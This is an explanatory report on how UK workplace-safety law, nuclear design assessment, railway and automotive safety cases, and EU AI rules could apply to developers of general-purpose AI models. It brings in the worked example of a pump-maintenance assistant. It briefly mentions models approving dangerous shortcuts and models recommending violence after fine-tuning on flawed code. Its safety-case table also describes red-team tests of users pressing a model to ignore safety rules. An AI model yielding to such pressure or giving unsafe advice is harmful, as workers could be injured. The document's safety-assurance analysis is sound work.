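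Publishing the weights also has safety benefits. If a chemical company runs its own copy, the developer cannot update the model without the company knowing. Outsiders can also examine the model. Domingues and colleagues could compare eight models under identical conditions only because the developers had released them. These benefits might easily outweigh the developer's loss of control for a small model that gives pump advice, but probably not for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a single altered copy could do the harm and nobody could recall it.

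## Intended use, foreseeable use and the supplier's duty

In 1987, Parliament widened the duties of workplace equipment suppliers to cover any use they could reasonably foresee. Since then, suppliers have had only a weak argument that they owe no duty for uses they never had in mind. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights, or sells access to the model, might make the same argument because it cannot list every job that customers will give the model. It is less certain whether the wider duty applies to AI models.

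### Intended use, foreseeable use and misuse

A product's intended use is the one its supplier designs it for and describes in the instructions and advertising. Its reasonably foreseeable uses are all those a sensible supplier would expect, including foreseeable misuse, which goes against the supplier's intentions or instructions. For example, a screwdriver maker should expect people to open paint tins with its screwdrivers.

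British machinery regulations from 2008 already require a manufacturer's risk assessment to determine both a machine's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The manufacturer must then eliminate or minimise the hazards it finds.

The pump assistant is intended to answer maintenance questions from trained fitters. The software firm should also expect apprentices to use it, and fitters to ask about compressors and boilers. The firm should expect some misuse too, such as a fitter running late who asks the assistant to agree that isolating the pump is unnecessary.

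### What section 6 requires

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". The supplier does not have to specify a single use. The table sets out the main duties, with suggestions for how a model developer might meet them.

| Provision | What the Act requires | What a model developer might do |
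|---|---|---|
| 6(1)(a) | Design the article to be safe whenever someone at work sets, uses, cleans or maintains it, so far as is reasonably practicable | Train the model to warn about dangerous steps |
| 6(1)(b) | Carry out the tests needed to meet that duty | Test advice on hazardous work as well as office tasks |
| 6(1)(c) | Tell customers which use the article "is designed or has been tested" for, and what they must do to use it safely | State which tasks and tools the tests covered |
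| 6(1)(d) | Send revised information when a serious risk becomes known, so far as is reasonably practicable | Tell customers that an update has made dangerous advice more likely |
| 6(2) | Research the risks of the design and reduce them (designers and manufacturers only) | Look for failures that no customer has reported |

The information duty suits general-purpose models surprisingly well because it covers the use a product was designed for or has been tested for. A developer may be unable to name a single use it designed the model for, but it knows what it tested. If it tested the model on programming and office work, it can say so, and a chemical company will then know that the developer has not tested the model's advice on pumps.

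Section 6 also limits suppliers' duties. Suppliers need not repeat someone else's tests if it is reasonable to rely on the results, so the software firm could rely on the developer's tests, although this is harder to justify once the firm has fine-tuned the model. The duties also cover only matters within the supplier's control. This helps a developer whose customer has written a bad scaffold, but it does not excuse faults in the developer's own weights or filters.

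A supplier can also pass some of its design duty to a customer. Under section 6(8), the customer must promise in writing to take specified steps that are sufficient to make the article safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. The chemical company might promise the software firm that a second fitter will check every isolation before anyone opens a pump. A general promise to use the model responsibly specifies no steps, so it would probably not relieve the supplier. Even a promise that meets the requirements relieves the supplier only of the design duty, and only as far as is reasonable. The supplier must still inform its customers.

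Importers cannot use the limit on control, or a customer's undertaking, to avoid responsibility for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did. This could be a heavy burden for a British firm that resells an American or Chinese model, but it is unclear whether a firm that sends requests to a server abroad has imported anything.

### The 1987 change

The original version of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* required an article to be safe only "when properly used". Use did not count as proper if the user disregarded relevant information or advice from the article's designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier. A supplier could therefore narrow its duty by writing strict instructions. Under that wording, a developer could have told customers never to rely on its model for safety decisions, and then treated any such reliance as improper use.

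The Consumer Protection Act 1987 removed the words "when properly used". The design duty now applies whenever someone at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining the article. Section 6(10) excludes a danger only if it arises in a case "the occurrence of which could not reasonably be foreseen". This must be "shown", which suggests that the supplier has to prove it.

A court must still take instructions into account when it decides whether the supplier has met the design duty. But a warning is now one safety measure among several, and the supplier has to consider what happens when people ignore it. The 1987 Act also requires suppliers to provide customers with information, whereas the old wording only required them to make it available, so a developer may not have done enough just by posting a long safety report on its website.

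### Whether a model is an "article for use at work"

Section 6 covers a model only if it is an "article for use at work". Section 53 defines this as any plant designed for people to use or operate at work, or any article designed as a component of such plant. "Plant" includes machinery, equipment and appliances. The plant need not be designed exclusively for work, so home use of a model would not by itself exempt its developer from the duty.

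A factory robot controlled by a model is fairly easy to classify, since the robot is machinery and the model is arguably a component. The pump assistant is harder to classify because it does the work of a manual or a tool, but Parliament seems to have had physical objects in mind when it wrote the definition in 1974. Judges have disagreed about a similar question in commercial law. In *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator*, the Court of Appeal held in 2018 that software delivered electronically was not "goods" under the rules on commercial agents. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that it could be, at least when the customer paid for a permanent licence.

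The definition of "supply" causes more trouble because it covers only sale, lease, hire and hire-purchase. The customer of a hosted model receives answers but never possesses the model, and a developer that gives its weights away has not sold or hired them out. Such a developer has still designed the model, and designers owe duties under section 6 whether or not they also supply. The gap would mainly affect the information duties, which protect only people whom the developer has supplied with the article.

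The government has said that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). It was answering a question Lord Stevenson asked in May 2018 about workplace software that controls physical things, designs articles or supports human decisions affecting safety. It added that there is no set testing regime, and that suppliers must develop tests sufficient to show that their products are safe. Carnegie UK (2024), a charity that worked with Lord Stevenson on the question, has told a parliamentary committee that the government seems to share its view.

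The reply is useful evidence of official opinion, but it does not bind a court. It also does not explain how software meets the definition in section 53, or whether a hosted service differs from a program inside a machine. In October 2018 the minister Sarah Newton said that section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* generally applies to all devices used in the workplace, with exceptions such as medical devices, which have their own regulations. A later parliamentary question, also on Parallel Parliament, asked the Department for Work and Pensions to identify section 6 testing of AI software supplied to the department itself. The department's answer did not mention any testing.

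HSE also takes a broad view, saying that the Act applies whatever technology an employer uses. It regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery, equipment and products. It has planned guidance for 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, which would be a good place to settle the position of hosted models. Until HSE settles this, a cautious developer would assume that section 6 applies. Winning the argument about section 53 might not help the developer much, because a prosecutor could try to use the wider duty in section 3 instead.

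### When other people ignore instructions

The leading case on unforeseen use by others is *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty’s Inspector of Factories* (1990). *Judicial Interpretations of General Duties of Care* (Brooks, 1994) explains that Austin Rover, a car maker, hired a contractor to clean the sumps under its paint spray booths at weekends. The contractor told its staff to use only the thinners it provided, to stay out of a sump while someone was cleaning the booth above, and to use approved safety lamps. On the day of the accident, the staff ignored all three instructions. Thinners drained into a sump where a cleaner named Eldridge was working, and Eldridge died in a flash fire.

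A court convicted the contractor of failing in its duty to its own employee. Austin Rover was prosecuted separately under section 4, which covers people who control premises where others work. It won on appeal, and the House of Lords upheld that decision. Lord Jauncey held that someone in Austin Rover's position need not take further measures against "unknown and unexpected events".

Lord Jauncey gave the example of a warehouse owner who lets out an upper floor designed for a certain load. If the tenant stacks twice that weight on it, the floor is unsafe, even though the owner let it for lighter goods. But whether the owner should have done more depends on what the owner knew about the likely use, could control, and later learned about the actual use. A summary of the case by 2 Hare Court (2016), a barristers' chambers, makes the same distinction. Section 4 defines control widely, but how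 much someone must do depends partly on how much control they have.

Brooks thinks the decision was too lenient towards Austin Rover. People often disobey instructions, and an owner can often foresee that they will. The Lords found only that the prosecution had not proved the cleaners' conduct was foreseeable, not that it was unforeseeable. Brooks argues that the prosecution should have used section 3, under which foreseeability would have been a matter for the defence.

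Section 6 contains its own rule on foreseeability, so *Austin Rover* is only a guide to how a court might treat a model developer. The warehouse example suggests that this treatment would depend on how the developer supplies the model. A developer that publishes weights is like an owner who hands over the keys and never returns. Each request to a hosted model leaves a record, at least briefly, so its developer could notice that a customer had started asking about reactor temperatures. Privacy promises may limit how closely the developer looks, but it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about a use its own monitoring had flagged.

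### Foreseeing the risk, not the accident

*R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) makes it harder for a business to rely on someone else's strange behaviour as a defence. McManus and Balysz (2011), in *Sweet tangerine*, report that an employee died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine. The company argued that he had inexplicably ignored his instructions to isolate the machine before entering it, and that nobody could have foreseen this. The Court of Appeal heard the case together with one against Veolia, a waste company. Veolia blamed bad driving for an accident in which a lorry hit one of its vans beside a dual carriageway and the van killed a litter picker.

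Both companies lost. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that foreseeability helps to determine whether a risk exists, but the court asked only whether the general danger was foreseeable, not whether the companies could have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. The dangers were that a machine would trap someone who reached into it and that traffic would hit someone working beside it. Veal, whose firm acted in both cases, reports in *Controlled risks* that Hughes described "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

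The ruling concerned employers' duties under sections 2 and 3, but its reasoning fits the pump assistant well. If a fitter opened a pressurised pump after a wrong answer, the software firm could not defend itself by saying that nobody had foreseen that particular question, because it knew that fitters would ask about pressurised equipment and that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

What a business should foresee also changes as knowledge improves. The UK Supreme Court made this point in *Baker v Quantum*, the factory noise case. The official code of practice used a limit of 90 decibels, although quieter noise could damage some workers' hearing over many years. Lord Mance held that safety depends on "the general knowledge and standards of the times". Employers that followed the code were not in breach before 1990 for failing to protect workers from noise below 90 decibels. But two larger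 companies, which had understood the danger by early 1983, were in breach from 1985.

A frontier developer is usually in the position of those larger companies. It runs tests that nobody else can run and sees complaints from millions of users. If its results show that a model sometimes approves dangerous shortcuts, that risk is foreseeable to the developer even if the rest of the industry has not noticed it. Published research can make risks foreseeable to everyone else. In 2022 few customers could have foreseen that fine-tuning a model on flawed code might make it recommend violence, but today a competent deployer should know this.

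### A knife, a lathe and an office assistant

A supplier can owe a duty without choosing one use for its product. The manufacturer of a general-purpose kitchen and workshop knife, for example, knows that people will cut vegetables, open boxes and strip cable with it. It cannot assess every cut, but it can test whether a wet handle slips, whether the blade snaps under sideways pressure, and whether the sheath stays on. A blunt blade would make the knife useless, but the manufacturer would still have to consider a guard between the handle and the blade. If it sold the same knife to warehouses for opening boxes, it would also need a reason not to offer one with a retractable blade.

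Suppose a manufacturer sells a lathe with a guard and a manual that says never to run the lathe with the guard open. An operator opens the guard to clear some metal shavings, and the spinning workpiece catches a sleeve. Under the 1974 wording, the manufacturer could have argued that the operator was not using the lathe properly. Today that argument would probably fail, because anyone who has worked in a machine shop can foresee that an operator might open the guard. The manufacturer should have considered an interlock, a switch that stops the motor when the guard opens.

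Operators also defeat interlocks, often with tape or a magnet. The manufacturer might fit a switch that is harder to bypass, but it need not keep adding protection against more determined sabotage. At some point the cost of another measure would be far out of proportion to the small risk it removed. But if the manufacturer learns that many customers are taping over the switch, it may have to send them revised information about the danger.

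In the last case, a developer sells an AI model for office work, such as drafting letters and filling in spreadsheets. A chemical company connects it to a batch reactor and lets it control the cooling water. The model misreads a temperature and reduces the flow. The batch overheats and injures an operator.

If the model counts as an article, a court would ask whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen this kind of use, even if the developer intended to sell an office product. Controlling a reactor would be a surprising use for a letter-writing feature inside a word processor, with no way to send commands elsewhere. Such use would probably be foreseeable if the developer also sold tools for connecting the model to other software and advertised it as able to automate any business process.

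Even if the use was foreseeable, the developer would only have to do what was reasonably practicable, which would not include testing the model on every kind of chemical plant. The developer could easily tell customers that it had tested the model only on office tasks, and warn them not to let it control hazardous equipment without separate protection. It could also train the model to question a request to run a reactor. If the chemical company wanted to go ahead, the developer could ask for a written undertaking to install an independent system that shuts the reactor down at a set temperature, whatever the model does. Installing that system would be a specified step of the kind section 6(8) requires.

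Most of the responsibility would still fall on the chemical company, which chose the use, knew the chemistry, and could have fitted the shutdown system itself. Work equipment regulations also require employers to provide suitable equipment, with suitability judged by what they could reasonably foresee. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the Court of Appeal interpreted this test strictly against employers in one ruling, partly because of the European directives behind the regulations. If a contractor connected the model to the reactor, the contractor could also have a duty under section 6(3), which requires installers to ensure that the way they install an article does not make it unsafe.

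### How EU law treats intended purpose

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. That purpose largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk and is subject to the strictest rules. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

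This gives companies more certainty than section 6, but it also lets a provider influence its own obligations by describing its product narrowly. The Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to a customer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. This may or may not apply to the chemical company. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants generally, though separate rules on machinery and pressure equipment could make the high-risk rules apply to some of them.

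Many of these duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the same amendment changes the EU's machinery regulation. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

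The new Product Liability Directive is closer to section 6, because it covers reasonably foreseeable use. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, so the difficulties with section 53 do not arise. An injured operator could claim under it, but the chemical company could not recover the cost of its reactor, because the directive excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes.

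Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of the product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. A developer that made its hosted model worse without announcing the change could therefore not defend itself by showing that the first version was sound. Neither EU law binds a developer that sells only in Great Britain, but few large developers sell only there.

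### When almost any use is foreseeable

Section 6(10) was meant to protect suppliers from responsibility for uses they could not have expected. That protection is valuable to a lathe maker, because people use lathes for only a few things. A general-purpose model can advise on almost any job that people describe in words, and its developer knows this and often advertises it. If nearly every use is foreseeable, section 6(10) excludes almost nothing. The developer would seem to owe a duty for millions of uses it has never considered, and the test would not help it decide where to start.

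The law usually requires a business to foresee kinds of harm rather than individual events. *Tangerine* applied this to safety at work, and negligence law has a similar rule. A 1963 Court of Appeal judgment, published by BAILII, traces that rule to *The Wagon Mound*, where the question was whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". A developer could similarly group uses by the harm they could cause. For example, someone who asks about a pump, boiler or lathe may start work on it while it still holds pressure or electrical power. The developer can test for that risk with a sample of such questions and train the model to mention isolation whenever it answers one.

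The EU has taken roughly this approach with the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act requires their developers to assess "systemic risks" rather than every intended purpose. It defines these risks partly by reasonably foreseeable harm to things like public health and safety.

The answer makes the developer's task manageable but does not narrow the duty. Both companies in *Tangerine* lost because the court described the risk in general terms. The limits must come from another part of the test, which Lord Goff described in *Austin Rover* when he said that a court must weigh the likelihood of a risk against the cost of eliminating it. A remote use may therefore be foreseeable and still justify only a cheap precaution, such as a warning. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which the Supreme Court discussed in *Baker*, a mine roof fell because of a rare geological fault that nobody could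 detect beforehand. The owner could have propped up every roof in the mine, but the House of Lords held that this was not reasonably practicable because the danger was very rare and the props would have been expensive and given only incomplete protection.

People can also disagree about how broadly to define each kind of harm. In *The Wagon Mound*, oil from a ship fouled a wharf and later caught fire. The court treated fouling as foreseeable and fire as unforeseeable, so the shipowner did not have to pay for the fire damage. Had the court asked only whether spilled oil might damage a wharf, the owner would have lost. A developer could likewise define its categories of harm so broadly that they are useless for testing, or so narrowly that each new accident falls outside them.

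A developer could sensibly group uses that the same precautions make safer. Isolating equipment protects people who repair pumps and people who repair lathes, so the developer can test those uses together. It doesn't protect a cleaner who asks which chemicals are safe to mix, so that use belongs in a separate group with its own tests.

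## Generic and site-specific safety cases

Reactor designers, like AI developers, often have to argue that a product is safe before they know who will use it or where. British regulators therefore divide the safety case in two. The designer prepares a generic case based on stated assumptions about the site and the operator. The company that builds the reactor must then show, in a site-specific case, that those assumptions hold at its site.

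### Generic Design Assessment

ONR and the Environment Agency examine new designs through Generic Design Assessment (GDA). ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) traces GDA to a 2006 government energy review. The regulators hoped that settling a standard design early would save time and reduce surprises for investors. GDA is voluntary, and its results have no legal force. Ministers decide which designs the regulators assess, and the energy department's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (DESNZ, 2022) sets out how to apply.

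The company that submits a design, usually the firm that sells the reactor, is called the "requesting party". In the first step, which takes about a year, it agrees the scope with the regulators and identifies where its documents fall short of British expectations. ONR then spends about a year looking for "showstoppers", fundamental problems that would rule the design out in Britain. In the final step, which takes about two years, ONR's specialists examine samples of the detailed evidence. ONR thinks a mature design already assessed by a foreign regulator could complete the process in half the time.

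The regulators need to know which design they are assessing, so the requesting party lists every document that defines it and freezes the list on an agreed date, known as the design reference point. The safety case must describe exactly that design. The requesting party can still change the design afterwards, but it must sort each change by its possible effect on safety and alert ONR to the more significant ones.

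The requesting party must also describe a hypothetical site. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) calls this description the generic site envelope. It covers the source of cooling water, the grid connection, the nearby population, the distance to the boundary fence, the weather, and hazards such as earthquakes and floods. The requesting party chooses how broad to make the envelope. A broader envelope suits more sites but makes the design harder to justify. A later customer who picks a site outside the envelope must do extra safety analysis and perhaps redesign part of the plant.

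ONR expects an ALARP argument even at this early stage. A foreign designer may have made its main choices without considering ALARP. ONR does not ask it to repeat that work, but the designer has to explain how it made those choices and why the result is consistent with the duty. It should also start any necessary design changes without waiting for ONR to ask. The designer need only show that risks "are capable of being reduced" to ALARP, since some measures depend on decisions that only an operator can make.

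ONR records the more important of these open matters as "assessment findings", which the future operator must resolve. To do so, the operator might need information about the site, a choice of supplier, or tests on equipment that nobody has built yet. Problems with the design itself are more serious. If ONR thinks the designer can solve them, it issues only an interim acceptance until the designer has done so.

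A successful design receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation from ONR. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* (2023) describes the matching document on environmental protection, the Statement of Design Acceptability. ONR's confirmation lasts ten years, though new information can undermine it sooner. To renew it, the company must review the whole case and may have to make any improvements that have become reasonably practicable.

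### The EPR and the Rolls-Royce SMR

The EPR, a large reactor designed by the French companies EDF and AREVA, was among the first designs to enter GDA, in 2007. It obtained both acceptance documents in December 2012, according to ONR's *Active assessments*. The designers and regulators agreed on 82 design changes during the assessment. One added a short straight length of pipe to the reactor's cooling circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. The main reason for assessing designs early is that such changes are far more expensive to make in a finished reactor than on a drawing.

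The control systems were a bigger problem. Every control and safety system in the original design relied on software, and the two technologies it used came from the same company, so one hidden bug might have disabled both. Regulators in other countries raised similar objections.

Rolls-Royce SMR's smaller reactor, which the company plans to assemble from factory-made modules, is still going through the process. The first step began in April 2022 and the second in April 2023. The detailed step began on 31 July 2024, according to Rolls-Royce SMR's *GDA process*. ONR expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026.

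Several newer designs are at earlier stages of assessment. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026) reported the start of the Natrium assessment in June, and its *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reported that the government directed regulators to begin assessing the Xe-100 in September. Acceptance does not guarantee a customer. Four designs have completed the full process, but only the EPR has gone on to construction in Britain.

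### What the site-specific case adds

ONR licenses companies, not designs. According to Exley's *(ONR) Regulatory Requirements to support new nuclear build* (2024), it licenses a particular company to carry out particular activities on one site, and must first be satisfied that the company is capable of doing so. The company cannot sell or transfer the licence (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*).

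The licensee's safety case replaces the assumed site with the real one, including its ground conditions, flood levels and neighbours. It also covers the equipment the company has bought and the people who will run the plant. The licensee must also answer the assessment findings. To make this possible, the designer records every assumption in its safety case throughout GDA, including those about operating rules, maintenance and emergency arrangements, and gives the record to the licensee at the end. ONR later checks whether the licensee understands the case and takes responsibility for it.

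A licence alone does not allow nuclear construction. ONR sets hold points, stages that the licensee may not pass without permission, and usually asks for a new safety report at each one:

| Hold point | What ONR assesses first |
|---|---|
| First concrete important to nuclear safety | A site-specific pre-construction safety report |
| Start of commissioning, when staff test the installed systems | A pre-commissioning safety report |
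| Start of operation | A pre-operational safety report |

At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where EDF is building two EPRs, ONR granted the licence in late 2012 but did not permit construction of the first reactor's main buildings until late 2018.

### EDF's 7,000 design changes

In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, announced higher costs and further delays. Its newsletter said the design had been "substantially adapted to meet British regulations with 7,000 design changes", which required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Journalists increasingly named ONR as the only cause, although EDF had not.

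A review by ONR (2024) could not identify the 7,000 changes individually. ONR believes that about 5,000 date from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018 and another 2,000 from the start of detailed design in 2019. It had no breakdown of the 5,000. In the detailed phase, EDF classed 7% of changes as having a significant impact. If that share applies to the 2,000, the number is:

2,000 × 0.07 = 140

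Some of those 140 changes would have been unrelated to nuclear safety, because EDF's top class also includes changes with a large effect on cost or schedule. Many of the 7,000 came from experience at other EPRs or from conditions at the site, and others fell under the Environment Agency or HSE. ONR also could not confirm that the steel and concrete figures compared like with like.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had an interest in the answer because it was reviewing its own influence. A count of changes is also a poor measure of cost, since one new control system can cost more than correcting a thousand drawings. ONR accepts that the changes agreed during the Generic Design Assessment took more work than EDF and AREVA had estimated. The figure of 7,000 is probably a fair count of the design changes, but it is poor evidence that regulators caused most of them.

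In practice, a frozen design can still change. EDF seems to have made thousands of changes after the EPR's acceptance in 2012, and the generic case remained useful because the company recorded the changes and reassessed the parts of the case they affected.

### Replication at Sizewell C

EDF's next British project, Sizewell C in Suffolk, is meant to copy Hinkley Point C as closely as possible. Exley says that Hinkley's site-specific safety report is more relevant to Sizewell C than the generic one, which dates from about 2011. The EPR's ten-year design acceptance had also expired before ONR licensed Sizewell C in 2024.

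ONR's *Strategy for the Regulation of Replication on SZC* (2023) sets out how far the operator can rely on the earlier plant. The template is the preceding reactor as built, just before commissioning, rather than the original drawings. Hinkley's second reactor is therefore the template for Sizewell's first, which is the template for Sizewell's second. ONR accepts that the operator can generally copy the template without reopening ALARP arguments it has already justified, as long as the overall risk is low, the gap between projects is reasonable and the operator makes a suitable case.

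Replication covers only what the Hinkley safety case already covers. It excludes differences in geology and layout, any natural hazard more severe than Hinkley's case allows for, obsolete parts, and equipment from a supplier that is no longer available. If more than ten years pass between the final design of one reactor and the pre-construction case for the next, the operator must review the whole design again.

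ONR staff disagreed about how much more to ask of Sizewell's operator. Some argued that it should systematically look for every relevant change since Hinkley, because a design that was ALARP for one plant may not be ALARP for a later one. Others wanted it to concentrate on changes with a measurable safety benefit. They pointed out that Hinkley's risk was already low and that a new feature brings its own risks, whereas a copied system will have gone through several rounds of commissioning elsewhere.

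The strategy is closer to the second view. ONR inspectors should not normally spend time on a change unless it would noticeably reduce the station's overall risk. An inspector who wants to challenge replication must put a case to a panel, including the possible harm to safety from an unproven change. The legal duty has not changed, and ONR still expects the operator to make cheap improvements that bring a notable benefit. In 2022, ONR had also asked for a way to reconsider options rejected for Hinkley that might be feasible at Sizewell. For example, moving a wall may be grossly disproportionate once builders have poured the foundations, but easy at a site where work has barely begun.

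### Safety cases for supplied components

GDA is an imperfect model for AI because it assesses a whole power station. ONR will not carry out a GDA for a safety system on its own, and says it is "not in the position to qualify" components that may have a range of applications, as a general-purpose AI model does. Railway and car engineers have more experience of assessing such components.

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, defines three kinds of safety case. A generic product case covers a component that could go into many systems, such as a signalling computer. A generic application case covers a type of system that uses the component, such as an automatic level crossing. A specific application case covers one installation, such as the crossing on a particular road, and deals separately with its design and physical construction.

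"Safety-related application conditions" link the cases by stating what the next company must do for the argument to remain valid. The computer's manufacturer might require that its cabinet stay below 70°C and that a technician test a certain relay every year. The company designing the crossing must either show that it meets each condition or pass it on to the railway. It can fit a fan to meet the temperature limit, but it must pass on the annual test because only the railway can send the technician.

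ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, has a similar idea called a "safety element out of context". A company can develop a chip or a piece of software before any carmaker has chosen it. The company writes down what it assumes the car will require and what the rest of the car will do, as "assumptions of use". Suppose a chip sends a warning when it detects an internal fault, and its maker assumes that the car will respond within 10 milliseconds. The carmaker has to check this assumption. If the car takes 50 milliseconds, the carmaker must change the car, have the chip changed, or show that the longer delay is still safe.

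Both standards suit AI models better than GDA does, because the supplier needn't know the final product. But ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, and an AI model can give a dangerously wrong answer when nothing has broken. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm caused by systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

### A generic case for an AI model

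An AI developer could write its generic case in the same form. The developer would state what it has shown about the model, what each claim assumes, and what the deployer therefore has to prove. The table gives some possible entries.

| Developer's generic claim | Assumption passed to the deployer | Deployer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Given the right document, the model gives a wrong instruction in at most 1 in 500 answers | The deployer's search finds the right document | Search tests on questions whose correct document is known |
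| The model refuses dangerous requests | The filters are on and nobody has fine-tuned the model | A record of the settings, and new refusal tests after any fine-tuning |
| The model asks before taking an action that it cannot undo | The scaffold sends the question to a person able to say no | Trials with real staff, including at busy times |
| The model keeps to safety rules when users press it to ignore them | The rules are in the system instructions | Tests in which users argue, plead or claim to be in a hurry |
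| The results apply to one dated version | The deployer uses that version and retests before changing it | Logs showing which version gave each answer |

The three railway levels fit the pump assistant. The AI model is the generic product, the software firm's assistant is the generic application, and its use at one chemical works is the specific application.

Suppose that the developer has demonstrated the first claim in the table. The software firm tests its search tool and finds that it returns the manual for the wrong pump 3% of the time. When that happens, the model gives a wrong instruction in half its answers. The overall error rate is:

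(0.97 × 0.2%) + (0.03 × 50%) ≈ 1.7%

That is about one answer in 60, more than eight times the developer's figure. The developer's claim is true but rests on a false assumption.

The firm could solve this by having the fitter scan a label on the pump before asking a question, so that the assistant opens only the matching manual. If this cuts wrong manuals to 0.1%, the error rate falls to:

(0.999 × 0.2%) + (0.001 × 50%) ≈ 0.25%

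This is one answer in 400. To support the 0.1% figure with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 3,000 test searches with no wrong manuals. A computer can run those overnight, so the firm would have little excuse under ALARP for leaving them out.

The solution adds the assumption that the labels are correct. Neither the developer nor the software firm can check this, so the firm passes the condition on to the chemical company. Suppose the company inspects its 600 pumps and finds nine with the wrong label. At that rate, 1.5% of scans would open the wrong manual, and about one answer in 100 would be wrong. New labels cost almost nothing, so the company should replace the nine wrong ones before any fitter uses the assistant.

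Even one wrong answer in 400 may be too many when a fitter is about to open a pressurised pump. The chemical company would still have to consider further measures, such as having a second fitter check the isolation. In its site-specific case, the company would also have to show that the second fitter checks the isolation independently rather than asking the same assistant.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

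The most obvious difference is that nobody licenses the deployer. A nuclear designer can leave difficult matters to the operator because ONR will examine the operator's competence and can refuse to let it build. Most companies can start using a hosted AI model with little more than an account and a means of payment. A developer that writes "the deployer will check the search results" in its safety case has no reason to believe it unless somebody looks. It could ask for test results before allowing hazardous uses, or justify the model on the assumption that many deployers will do nothing. For severe misuse it has to assume the worst of some customers. (How developers enforce conditions belongs with operating limits and usage policies.)

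Model updates are a smaller obstacle than they appear. The EPR changed thousands of times, but EDF had a record of each version and knew which parts of the safety case each change affected. A deployer can do the same only if the developer tells it what has changed. The developer could give version numbers to both the model and its list of assumptions, and state which claims it has retested with each update. For example, if the developer reported that an update made the model more likely to rely on any document it receives, the software firm would know to repeat its search tests.

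Deployers also see much less of the evidence than nuclear site operators do. Sizewell C has full access to Hinkley's pre-construction safety report. Designers in GDA must publish their main safety documents, except for commercial secrets and security-sensitive material. AI developers publish safety reports on their major models, but a customer rarely sees the test questions, the individual failures or the results for its own kind of work. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, which is useful but much less than the full evidence.

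Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case private. Published test questions end up in training data, and details of how testers defeated a filter would help other people defeat it. The railway industry partly solves this problem by letting independent assessors examine a manufacturer's full safety case and report on it to customers. An AI deployer could rely on a similar report if it stated which version and which uses the assessor had examined.

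The site envelope is the hardest part of a generic safety case to copy for AI models. Engineers can measure a site's flood height, earthquake strength and population, and a designer can choose values that cover most places where anyone would want to build. Nobody has agreed on equivalent measurements for the uses of an AI model. A chemical works and a school may send the model almost identical questions about mixing two substances, with very different consequences.

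A developer could still set rough limits, for example by covering only answers in English to trained adults, where a person checks each answer before acting and a mistake could injure at most a few people. The pump assistant would probably fall inside those limits, but a model controlling a reactor's cooling water would not. These limits are far cruder than a flood height, and deployers could argue about what counts as a check. But GDA allows a designer to choose a narrow envelope, and an AI developer could do the same. The commercial drawback is that most customers would then fall outside the envelope and have to produce more evidence of their own.

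### Reusing an assessment under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, allows something close to replication. A developer that signs the code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. It can then skip some of the work the code would otherwise require, including independent outside evaluation.

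A new model qualifies only if its developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that harm. The model must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, than the reference model on suitable quick tests, and the developer must know of no change in its design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually choose one of its own.

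The code uses the same basic reasoning as ONR, that the earlier assessment covers the new product as long as the differences do not matter. But it is stricter about long chains of comparison. Sizewell's second reactor copies its first, which copies one at Hinkley. Under the code, by contrast, a new model normally has to go through the full assessment before it can become a reference, so a developer should not be able to release ten models that are each "similar" only to the one before.

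The code is more lenient than ONR about the first reference in a chain. A model already on the market when the code appeared can serve as a reference without having completed the code's full assessment, if the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Hinkley's design had been through GDA and years of further scrutiny before January 2022, when ONR supported the principle of copying it.

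The test is also of little use to the software firm. A less capable model will usually score lower on tests of dangerous abilities, and so count as "safer", but it may well give worse advice about pumps, so the firm would still have to repeat its own accuracy tests.

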